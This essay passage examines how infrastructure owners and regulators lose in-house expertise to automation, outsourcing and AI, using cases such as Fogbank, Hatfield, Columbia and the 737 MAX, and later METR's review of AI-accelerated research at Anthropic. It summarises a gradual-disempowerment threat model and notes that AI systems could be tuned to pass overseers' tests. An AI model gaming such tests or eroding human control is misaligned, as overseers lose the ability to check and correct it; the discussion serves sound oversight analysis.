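Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that some skills become obsolete, and give the examples of handwriting after typing and changing gear after the automatic gearbox. Few people mind that clerks can no longer add up long columns of figures in their heads. Maintaining an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning a useful one. An operator who practises everything that operators did in 1980 will get too little practice at running today's plant.

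Mental arithmetic is a favourable case, though. If a calculator breaks, there is another on the next desk that won't break for the same reason, and the work can usually wait until someone fetches it. A clerk who can't add quickly can also still spot an obvious error, such as a total of 4,000 pounds for two loaves of bread.

A company can let a skill fade if, when the system fails, something other than the person will do the job or the service can safely stop until the system is back. The people responsible must also still be able to recognise a bad result. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues see the danger in workers remaining accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough.

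Manual skill matters most when operators have a few minutes to act and stopping the plant would do serious harm. Bainbridge pointed out that when a failure unfolds within seconds, no operator can respond in time, however skilled. Such a process needs reliable automatic protection, and if engineers can't provide it and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build it. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant can do it automatically.

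By this standard, TenneT could probably let its operators lose the skill of inventing clever substation layouts, because if GridOptions failed, they could use a familiar layout and pay power stations to change their output. They would still need to know how to recognise an overload and carry out the switching. At Yokkaichi, operators can forget the old way of setting the valves only if it is acceptable for the plant to stop until the AI is back.

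A second AI system could also serve as the fallback, but only if it fails independently of the first. Two systems that share a supplier, a data feed or a faulty sensor may fail at the same time.

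## How expertise is lost between generations and what rebuilding costs

An operator who gets rusty can practise, but an occupation that stops taking in beginners loses its skill as its members retire, even if each stays excellent to the end. The loss is slow, and the people in charge may see nothing wrong for years.

### Why the shortage appears ten years late

In a hypothetical occupation with 1,000 experts, 4 percent of the experts leave each year and a beginner needs ten years of training. Employers take on 40 trainees a year to replace the 40 experts who leave. All the trainees finish, so about 400 are in training at any time. Then employers cut the yearly intake to 10.

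For ten years the number of experts doesn't change, because people who started before the cut keep qualifying at 40 a year. From year 11 only 10 qualify:

experts next year = 0.96 × experts this year + newly qualified

Suppose employers notice the shortage and restore the intake to 40 after year 20.

| End of year | Trainees | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 100 | about 750 |
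| 30 | 400 | about 580 |
| 40 | 400 | about 720 |
| 50 | 400 | about 815 |

Restoring the intake adds no experts until year 30, because the new trainees also need ten years to become experts. Thirty years after employers restored the intake, the occupation is still 185 experts short.

To get back to 1,000 experts by year 40, employers would have to take on about 73 trainees a year instead of 40. But by year 30 they would have 730 trainees and only 580 experts to teach them, where there used to be five experts for every two trainees. Extra money wouldn't quickly fix this shortage of teachers.

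The trouble starts at the end of year 10, when the employers' position looks excellent. They have as many experts as ever and 300 fewer trainees to pay, and their average employee is more experienced than before. The manager who cut the number of trainees may well have been promoted because of these results.

Real workforces can shrink faster than this, because people rarely leave at a steady 4 percent. An employer that hired most of its engineers around the same time will lose most of them close together. The fall could be harmless if AI tools let 580 people do what 1,000 did before, but an employer relying on this still needs to know how many people the work would take without the tools.

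### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

Hiring of junior workers seems to be falling in software. Using records from a large American payroll company, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to generative AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment by July 2025 was nearly 20 percent below its peak. Lichtinger and Hosseini found in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) that American firms that adopted generative AI cut junior positions relative to other firms, mainly by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing them.

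Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. All of this affected young programmers at about the time ChatGPT appeared. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption of the wider American labour market since ChatGPT's release, though a measure of the whole workforce could easily miss a change confined to beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had made almost no difference to pay or working hours in Denmark. In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but did find tentative signs that those occupations were hiring fewer young people.

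The fall in junior software jobs is probably real, but it is unclear how much of it AI caused. None of these studies counted trainee grid controllers or water engineers, so they don't show that infrastructure is losing the people who would replace its current staff. For employers planning ahead, the cause matters mostly because it affects whether hiring will recover by itself. If hiring doesn't recover, the gap in experienced staff in ten years will be the same whether AI or interest rates caused it.

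### What good records leave out

An employer might accept the gap and rely on good records to train people later. The history of nuclear weapons is an unusually strong test of that plan, because governments cared a great deal about the result and some started with another country's design.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that much of what nuclear weapons designers know exists only in the designers themselves, not in words, equations or diagrams. If design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, the weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, be uninvented, and people who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of them.

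The version of this study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with designers at the American weapons laboratories. They said that a new designer, even one with the right background in physics, took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. They estimated that the United States had only 50 to 70 good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but had given up, saying it was "too dynamic."

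Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and they decided to copy it because that seemed safer than using their own design. The copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

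When Britain set out to copy the American atomic bomb, it could draw on more than twenty of its own scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first bombs. They helped write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work done there. In 1944 British planners expected their whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The team took five years to build the bomb and had to change the American design.

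These durations overstate the role of tacit knowledge. Each country also had to produce the nuclear material, and Britain had less money and fewer spare engineers than the United States. The designers who stressed their own judgement were often arguing against a nuclear test ban that would have ended much of their work, though MacKenzie points out that colleagues who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of judgement either. And the first test of every overseas programme seems to have succeeded. So a determined state can re-create lost know-how with about as much effort as it took to create it the first time, and good documents reduce that effort less than planners expect.

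### Fogbank

The United States later had to relearn how to make Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. American factories made it in the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76. By then the NNSA had dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had also kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

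NNSA saw the risk and had a sensible plan. It would open a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute in case that failed. But the factory opened about a year late, after a dispute over which safety rules applied. It was the first new manufacturing plant at the site in 30 years, so people were also out of practice at building factories. Money for the pilot plant went to other programmes for a time. NNSA also dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank, having made it before. In a review of an earlier warhead, NNSA had itself warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

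In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. A crash effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million:

| What the money paid for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute after all | $23 million |
| Keeping the assembly plant ready while it waited | $24 million |

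(Some accounts count the $23 million twice and arrive at $92 million.) Part of the largest item paid for maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble.

NNSA denied having forgotten how to make Fogbank. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it admitted only that retirements "further complicated" building a new factory. The Center, which opposed using the affair as an argument for new weapons, thought that bad management had done at least as much damage as missing expertise. GAO's evidence partly supports this, since the delay in opening the factory almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. But the factory needed those two years only because nobody could tell the new staff how to make Fogbank.

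Los Alamos reported in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009 that the old process had left a particular impurity in Fogbank, and that a later step depended on it. Nobody had written this down because the original makers hadn't known it. The new factory's Fogbank was worse because its ingredients were better purified. Even complete records of what the old staff knew, or interviews with them, would not have revealed the cause. Uninterrupted production would have preserved the impurity by luck, at least until somebody improved the purification. Once the new team understood the problem, which its predecessors never had, it added the impurity on purpose and measured it.

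### Britain's Astute submarines

Fogbank was a single material, but Britain let its ability to design a whole submarine run down between the Vanguard class, which carries the country's nuclear missiles, and the Astute class of attack submarines that followed. The yard at Barrow began building the first Vanguard in 1986 and delivered the last in 1999. Most of the designers had presumably finished long before the builders did, so the yard could be busy while the people needed to design its next submarines left.

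RAND, an American research institute that reviewed the programme for the Ministry of Defence in 2011, found that design and building skills had both deteriorated during the gap, which delayed Astute and raised its cost. It criticised the ministry for failing to foresee this effect or allow for the cost of rebuilding, rather than for the gap itself. The contract set aside about 5 percent for surprises, where 10 to 15 percent or more would be normal for a project this complex.

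Both the ministry and the yard underestimated the difficulty, in ways that AI buyers will recognize. The ministry wrongly assumed that three-dimensional design software would cut the hours needed to design and build the submarine. It also handed much of its former role to a contractor that had never done the work, and cut its team at the yard to two naval officers and two civilians. Payments depended partly on how much pipe and cable the yard had installed, so the yard installed them before the design was complete and later had to rip some out. The ministry eventually put about 30 people back at the yard.

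Britain then tried to avoid another gap. The National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2011* (2011) records that the government slowed work on the remaining Astute boats, partly so that the yard would still have work when the next class was ready. This added £200 million to the forecast cost and delayed the boats by an average of 28 months. Not all of the added cost and delay came from preserving skills, because the government also wanted to save money in the short term. Still, the figures give a rough idea of what a country may pay to keep a few thousand people in practice when it doesn't need what they build any sooner.

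### Practising without needing the product

Slowing production preserves expertise only if there is still something to produce. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992 and stopped developing new designs, so its weapons designers lost their main work and the best way to test it. In return, the laboratories got some of the world's most powerful computers and new experimental facilities. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, these helped them recruit and train a new generation.

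Maintaining old warheads doesn't exercise all the skills of designing a new one, so Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in its defence act for 2016. The law requires NNSA to keep exercising every capability needed to design, make and certify a warhead, and to pass knowledge and direct experience from one generation of designers to the next. Younger staff can take a design from first idea to prototype under people who have done it before, even if no warhead is produced. The exercise stops short of a nuclear explosion, so it can't show whether a designer's judgement would have been right. Similarly, a crew that practises restarting a dead grid in a simulator can't confirm that its decisions would work on the real grid.

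The best-known example of periodic rebuilding is at Ise in Japan, where carpenters rebuild the main Shinto shrines every twenty years, on a plot next to the old ones and to the same design. Other craftspeople remake the treasures inside. The first rebuilding took place in 690, the 62nd in 2013, and ceremonies for the next, due in 2033, began in 2025. The purpose is religious, but the interval is well suited to passing on a craft. A carpenter who helps at 20 can do skilled work at 40 and supervise at 60, so each rebuilding can include people who worked on the last two.

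Civil wars once interrupted the rebuilding for more than 120 years, in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The gap was far longer than anyone's working life, but the rebuilding resumed, presumably because carpenters elsewhere in Japan had kept building in wood. An occupation can recover from a long gap if people in a related one keep working. Water companies that give up manual operation could similarly relearn it from companies that still use it, but not if every company buys the same kind of system in the same decade.

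The work at Ise is easier to justify than an exercise done only for practice, because people want the shrine. The American designers know that their prototype may go into storage, and a company under pressure will be tempted to cancel work that produces only skills. Copying one fixed design also suits a shrine better than a power grid, where staff who have perfectly rehearsed the methods of 2006 may not be able to operate the equipment of 2026.

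### When dependence becomes hard to reverse

Dependence on an AI system becomes hard to reverse when rebuilding the human capacity to do its job takes longer than society can go without the service. The Navy could wait a year for its warheads because it replaced ageing parts in the old ones and kept them on its submarines, but a city can't go a year without water.

Both of these times can change. Simpler automation, a second supplier or borrowed staff can keep a service going while people train. The Congo got its telephone exchanges repaired in 1960 because other countries still had technicians to send. Rebuilding slows as the remaining experts leave, because they would have to teach the new staff.

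The earlier example shows how early employers have to act. Suppose that running the service without AI takes at least 600 experts, another assumed figure. With an intake of 10 a year, the number of experts drops below 600 in year 29. To prevent this, employers have to restore the full intake by year 19, when they still have nearly 800 experts, about a third more than the minimum. If they wait until the shortage is obvious, they will be about ten years too late, and during those ten years they won't be able to switch the AI off safely, whatever they find out about it.

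Switching off an AI system wouldn't bring back the people who could do its work. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that organisations often assume withdrawing a system is enough and expect the old abilities to return by themselves. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure lost skill, but the accountants whose software their employer replaced are a real example of the problem it describes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes this worry much further. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and citizens. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute in nearly all these roles, competition will push companies and states to use it, including those that would rather not. People then lose the leverage that came from being needed. Votes and consumer choices may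 also count for less as the institutions that respond to them come to depend on AI instead. Losses in one area make losses in another harder to resist, because whoever gains economic power can use it to influence laws and opinion. The paper argues that this could happen without any AI system seizing control or wanting to, and that the result could be irreversible.

This argument is about incentives, has little direct evidence so far, and covers far more than infrastructure. Even so, it gives a reason to doubt one assumption in the comparison of rebuilding time with waiting time, that somebody with authority will want to rebuild. In the cohort example, employers restore the trainee intake as soon as they notice the shortage. But a company that saves money by having no trainees, and whose competitors have none either, may notice the shortage and do nothing. A government that depends on that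 company might not feel able to force it to act.

AI could shorten the rebuilding. It can record what experts do in far more detail than any manual, answer trainees' questions at any hour, and generate thousands of practice emergencies. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than in a well-taught class. If AI cut the ten years of training to five, employers in the example could wait until year 24 to restore the intake.

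Even the Fogbank case gives this reply some support. The original makers couldn't have written down what the impurity did, but a continuous chemical record of every batch might have shown that it was always there, and software could have detected that good batches contained it. MacKenzie also accepts that computers and purchased equipment have made explicit, or unnecessary, much of what early weapons designers had to learn by hand.

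But the tutor in the Harvard course taught known physics to students who could check what they learned against textbooks and examinations. A trainee operator also has to learn what to do when equipment behaves in a way that nobody has recorded, and to take responsibility for the decision. Simulated emergencies can teach some of that, but only as well as the simulator matches the plant. If people are rebuilding expertise to replace an AI system that has failed or that they no longer trust, they can hardly rely on the same system to teach them. They would need to learn from an independent system, or learn while the first one still works and people who once ran the service without it can correct the lessons.

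## What happens when owners and regulators lose their own engineers

A company can lose its experts much faster through outsourcing than through retirement, because a single contract can move the work, and often the people who do it, to a supplier. The skill survives, but it now belongs to the supplier whose work the company has to check. The company still receives inspection records, test certificates and monthly reports, but over time it has fewer people who can tell good ones from bad ones.

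### Buying work that the buyer can't judge

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence goods" for things whose quality the buyer can't assess even after using them. Car repair is a common example. If a garage replaces a part and the car runs well, the driver still doesn't know whether the old part was worn out. Much infrastructure maintenance is similar, since a rail that hasn't broken may still be full of cracks.

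A seller of such services can skimp, or charge for work that nobody needed, so the buyer sends auditors. They deter a supplier who weighs costs against benefits only if

share of jobs audited × chance that the auditor recognises a fault × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose cheating on a job saves a contractor £1 million, the penalty for being caught is £10 million and the owner audits half of all jobs. If auditors recognise 40 percent of the faults in the jobs they audit, the expected penalty is £2 million, so cheating loses the contractor money. If they recognise only 10 percent, the expected penalty falls to £500,000 and cheating becomes profitable.

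| Jobs audited | Faults recognised in an audit | Expected penalty | Share of all faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | £2 million | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | £0.5 million | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | £1 million | 10% |

An owner that replaces its engineers with contract managers can go from recognizing 40 percent of the bad work it audits to recognizing 10 percent, even if it does as many audits as before. Auditing every job wouldn't fix this, because the expected penalty for bad work would only equal the gain from it.

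Fines may not deter an AI system, because it has no money to lose. They might lead its supplier to test the system more carefully, but the supplier can only correct the faults it finds. Catching a fifth of the faults can be enough with human contractors, because the threat of a penalty prevents most of the rest. If nothing deters an AI controller, catching a fifth leaves the other four fifths in service. An overseer therefore needs engineers who can recognise more faults than before, even though it may employ fewer engineers.

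### Hatfield and the rails nobody could vouch for

On 17 October 2000 a train from London to Leeds was travelling at 115 miles an hour near Hatfield when a rail broke. The derailment killed four people and injured 70, according to the North Mymms History Project (2023), a local history site. Investigators reconstructed the rail from more than 300 pieces and found cracks that had been there before the train arrived.

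Railtrack, the private company that had taken over Britain's tracks in the 1990s, was responsible for this one but contracted out its maintenance to the engineering company Balfour Beatty. According to a BreakingNews.ie report on the findings of the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), there were already proposals to replace the rail, and someone had inspected it by eye within the previous week. Railtrack also tested rails with ultrasound, but apparently nobody had developed its methods to find this kind of crack, which forms where wheels roll over the steel. A manager could therefore have read a file on that stretch of track, seen a recent inspection and a renewal proposal, and still not have known to stop the trains.

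HSE's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* listed responsibility for managing and maintaining the line as one of the root causes. The rail regulator's final report, in July 2006, strongly criticised Balfour Beatty's management of inspection and maintenance. That month the company's fine fell from £10 million to £7.5 million, according to Building, a trade magazine. The fine was large, but it followed a fatal crash, and the contractor would have paid nothing for equally poor work if the rail had held.

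After the crash, Railtrack didn't know the condition of its own network well enough to tell which other rails might break, so it imposed speed limits across the network, and passengers had months of delays. This was probably the right decision for a company in that position. Engineers with a good record of the rails could have slowed trains only at the worst places. The cost helped push Railtrack into administration a year later.

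Its successor, Network Rail, brought maintenance back in-house, but in February 2007 a train still derailed on faulty points at Grayrigg in Cumbria. SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment* reports that investigators found Network Rail had "an incomplete understanding" of the design, maintenance and inspection of its stretcher bars, which hold the moving rails of a set of points the right distance apart. Staff had also missed an inspection. Even after hiring the maintenance workers, the company still needed someone to study how the bars fail.

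### What NASA handed over before Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. Debris had struck shuttles on dozens of earlier missions without serious harm, and Government Executive's *Report spawns rethinking about NASA's reliance on contractors* (2003) reports that investigators believed this had made NASA complacent.

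The investigators began looking for underlying causes by asking whether NASA had set itself up for failure in 1996, when it handed the shuttle programme, then costing $3.2 billion a year, to the private sector. John Logsdon, a member of the investigation board, said that NASA had thought the shuttle was a mature system and had turned over many of its operations and, more importantly, many of its safety responsibilities to a single contractor. SpaceNews carried his remark in a statement from a union of NASA engineers, which had an interest in quoting him because it wanted more technical work for federal employees.

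The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices". One such practice is testing a system to understand why it isn't meeting its requirements. The shuttle's requirements didn't permit foam to hit the wing, so every strike was a reason to investigate, even when the crew landed safely.

The board also found that organisational barriers had blocked safety information and stifled professional disagreement. NASA still employed capable engineers, and while Columbia was in orbit some of them wanted pictures of the damaged wing, but managers didn't obtain them. More in-house engineers would have made little difference unless somebody had to act on what they said. An infrastructure company could repeat this mistake by keeping a few specialists to satisfy a regulator and letting a project manager overrule them whenever the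 AI system has a good record.

### The 737 MAX and the regulator that relied on Boeing

Regulators also outsource. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives check designs against FAA requirements on the agency's behalf, according to the trade site AirInsight.

Boeing's 737 MAX included new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. It took its input from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. In October 2018, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots fought it,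 until an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem. The aircraft crashed the next day, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found that the agency and Boeing had followed the established process. Yet the FAA didn't completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, until after the first crash. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, and its engineers struggled to fit oversight around their certification work.

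In 2016 a Boeing representative raised concerns inside the company, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, but never passed them to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler's report on the House investigation. People in this job answer to an employer that wants the aircraft approved. A whistleblower from the engine maker GE Aviation told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass.

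Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its phrase "grossly insufficient oversight" is harsher than anything in the inspector general's summary. But both conclude that delegation left the FAA poorly informed about the software that mattered most. There is still a reasonable case for delegation, since a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the inspector general credits the FAA with a historically excellent safety record. Delegation probably works well for familiar designs, where the regulator knows what to ask. MCAS was new technology in a model that dated from 1967, and the FAA's guidance didn't deal adequately with that combination. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations are still listed as open, including one to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft. AI controllers will mostly go into old plants, so the plants' regulators face the same difficulty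 of overseeing new technology in an old design.

### The intelligent customer in British nuclear power

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assumes that nuclear operators will use contractors, and tries to make sure the operators keep enough expertise to specify, understand and judge the technical work they buy. An organisation with this expertise is called an intelligent customer. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, sets out what this involves.

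The legal basis is Condition 36 of the site licence, which requires the operator to maintain enough money and people to run the site safely, and to control any organisational change that could affect safety. An operator that wants to contract out much of its technical work therefore has to assess the effect first and share the assessment with ONR. The operator's board should help examine the proposal, and commercial reasons must not override safety.

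An operator that hires a firm to write part of its safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe, has to check that the firm's people are qualified, that they use a suitable method and that their data and assumptions are right. It must know the limits of the analysis and be able to challenge it, though it doesn't need to know enough to do the detailed analysis itself. It should also be able to lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator. This is a good test of its understanding, because a manager who has only read the summary won't be able to answer many questions.

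Inspectors can ask how the operator knew that it needed outside help, where the specification came from and how it judged the bids. They can also ask what would happen if a contractor with scarce skills left. An outside reactor designer may know the plant better than anyone, but ONR never counts it as part of the operator's own safety capability. A company building a new station has to plan how that knowledge will move across to its own staff as construction proceeds. (ONR does count some contractors who work inside the operator's organisation under its training and rules, so the test isn't simply whose name is on the payslip.)

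ONR justifies all this partly by citing accidents and near misses in which decisions about contractors played a direct part, including the Buncefield oil depot explosion of 2005 and Deepwater Horizon in 2010. These cases support the need for the duty but don't show how well it works, and serious nuclear accidents are too rare in Britain for anyone to measure the difference it makes.

People who can challenge an analysis without doing it have usually done similar work earlier in their careers, often for a contractor. If AI takes over the detailed analysis at contractors too, fewer people will get that experience, and operators will have trouble hiring intelligent customers in 15 years. Operators may therefore need to do some analysis in-house, even where buying it would be cheaper, so that their staff learn to judge it.

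### Rickover's engineers

The US Navy went much further under Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer who ran its nuclear propulsion programme from the late 1940s until 1982. Private companies designed components and built the submarines, but the engineers at his headquarters, Naval Reactors, examined the designs in detail and could reject them. He placed representatives in shipyards and suppliers' plants who reported directly to him, so bad news didn't have to pass through the contractors' managers.

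Rickover interviewed candidates himself, looking for able young people, and had them trained from scratch. Officers studied reactor theory in a classroom for about six months and then spent about six more at a working reactor on land, so they had experience operating one before they joined a ship.

He also had unusual authority. He held posts in both the Navy and the civilian atomic energy agency, and his allies in Congress protected him from admirals who wanted him gone. A 1982 executive order gave his successors eight-year terms and responsibility for the reactors from design to disposal. Directors with terms that long have less reason to approve something that will fail in five years, because they expect to still be in the job when it does.

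The Navy says none of its reactors has ever had an accident. Much of the evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot fully verify this, but a large accident would have been hard to hide. The Columbia investigators thought well enough of the organisation to compare NASA with it.

Few infrastructure owners could copy Naval Reactors, which had one main product, a defence budget and officers who couldn't resign as soon as a supplier offered them more money. It could also dictate the design. A water company that buys an AI product has little say in how the developer built the underlying model, and much of that may be secret. Rickover's personal control also had dangers. In 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, which built its submarines, and it's hard to see who inside his organisation could have stopped him.

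Parts of the model are easier to copy and don't require an admiral. A utility could put its own engineer in the supplier's test team, send that engineer's findings straight to the board, and require anyone who approves the AI system's work to have done that kind of work themselves. Small utilities could share the cost of such an engineer.

### Utilities that buy AI

Electricity companies are buying AI for work that is hard to judge from results. Utility Dive reports that National Grid uses a system called GridCARE in New York to find spare capacity for large new customers, and that the New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data on vegetation. If a system misses a dangerous tree that doesn't fall this year, the company sees the same result as if the tree had been safe.

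In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that regulators are concerned these uses create new risks for critical infrastructure. Utilities will also have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The list is a sensible start, since the commission presumably didn't have a complete one before. The commission plans to compare the utilities' procedures with accepted frameworks for governing AI. But the 737 MAX also went through an accepted procedure, so the commission will need people who can tell whether a system works as its paperwork describes.

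In October, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quoted an expert who thought that most utilities couldn't work out afterwards what an AI system had done, why, or what information it had used. This is one person's judgement, and nobody seems to have counted how many utilities could.

*The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) explains that AI systems are hard to reproduce because a model can give different outputs for the same input and its behaviour also depends on data, configurations and policies. Suppose an AI system advises a water company on Monday that a pump can wait for repair, and the pump fails on Thursday. To find out what went wrong, engineers need the readings and documents the system used, the version of the model, its settings and its exact answer. If the supplier replaced the model on Wednesday and kept no copy, the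 engineers can ask the new model the same question, but its answer won't explain Monday's advice.

The utility may never have held some of that evidence. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain an automated decision often doesn't have the evidence to do so. The article is about European law and takes its examples from hiring, credit and customer complaints, but a utility that rents its AI from a supplier can be in the same position.

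A contract can fix part of this by requiring the supplier to preserve old versions and hand over the records, but someone at the utility has to be able to read those records. TenneT does better by checking its optimiser's plans in a separate simulator. Other utilities could collect past cases, including some where the obvious action was wrong, and test every new version of an AI system on them before it goes into service. They would have to choose the cases themselves and keep some from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the system to pass. Choosing the cases takes engineers who know which ones are hard, and a utility that has let those engineers go would have to ask the supplier to set the test.

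## What AI developers know that overseers do not

Even a utility that has kept its engineers can't learn everything about an AI system it buys. When a pump fails after the AI advised that the repair could wait, the engineers might ask how often the model misjudged worn pumps in the supplier's tests, what false sensor readings would cause it to give bad advice, and why it gave this advice.

The supplier may withhold its test results because a rival could learn from them, but then the utility doesn't know how much of the model's advice to check. The supplier has a better reason to withhold which false sensor readings would mislead the model, since attackers could use that information too. But without it, the utility doesn't know which sensors to guard most closely.

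Perhaps nobody can explain the advice itself. A large AI model computes its answer using billions of numbers set during training rather than chosen by engineers. Its developer can read every one of them and still be unable to explain in ordinary words why the model rated a pump as sound. The model will give reasons if asked, but those reasons are another output and may not match the calculation that produced the advice. The utility therefore can't tell whether a mistake is a rare slip or a flaw that will affect every similar pump. A law can force a supplier to hand over test results, and a vetted expert can study a dangerous trick in private, but neither measure can provide an explanation that the developer doesn't have.

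### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outsiders seldom find out how much a developer holds back, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an exception. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI at Anthropic. The company provided benchmark scores for models it hadn't released, data on training and computing power, and about fifteen interviews with staff. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to.

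Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Part of the evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

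Readers can't narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, but METR could say where the removals mattered. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, and wants Congress to subpoena the company.

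Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but called the details commercially sensitive. There is also a safety argument for the redactions, since they could keep rivals from speeding up AI development that some people think is already too fast. Outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for commercial or safety reasons.

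METR's access let it correct the public picture. In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator with only the public version would have had less reason to ask whether they had crossed it.

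But Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, and halfway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised redactions. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of the model Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. None of this seems to have stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

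A utility regulator might want to know how a model behaves inside a control system, though it has no need to know how fast Anthropic's research is going. It would start with less than METR had, probably with no AI specialists and no invitation from the developer. Its legal powers normally cover the utility rather than the company that built the underlying model.

### A secret that officials could check

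Cryptography lets a valve controller check that a command came from the control room, or that a software update came from the manufacturer. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the algorithms affected and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

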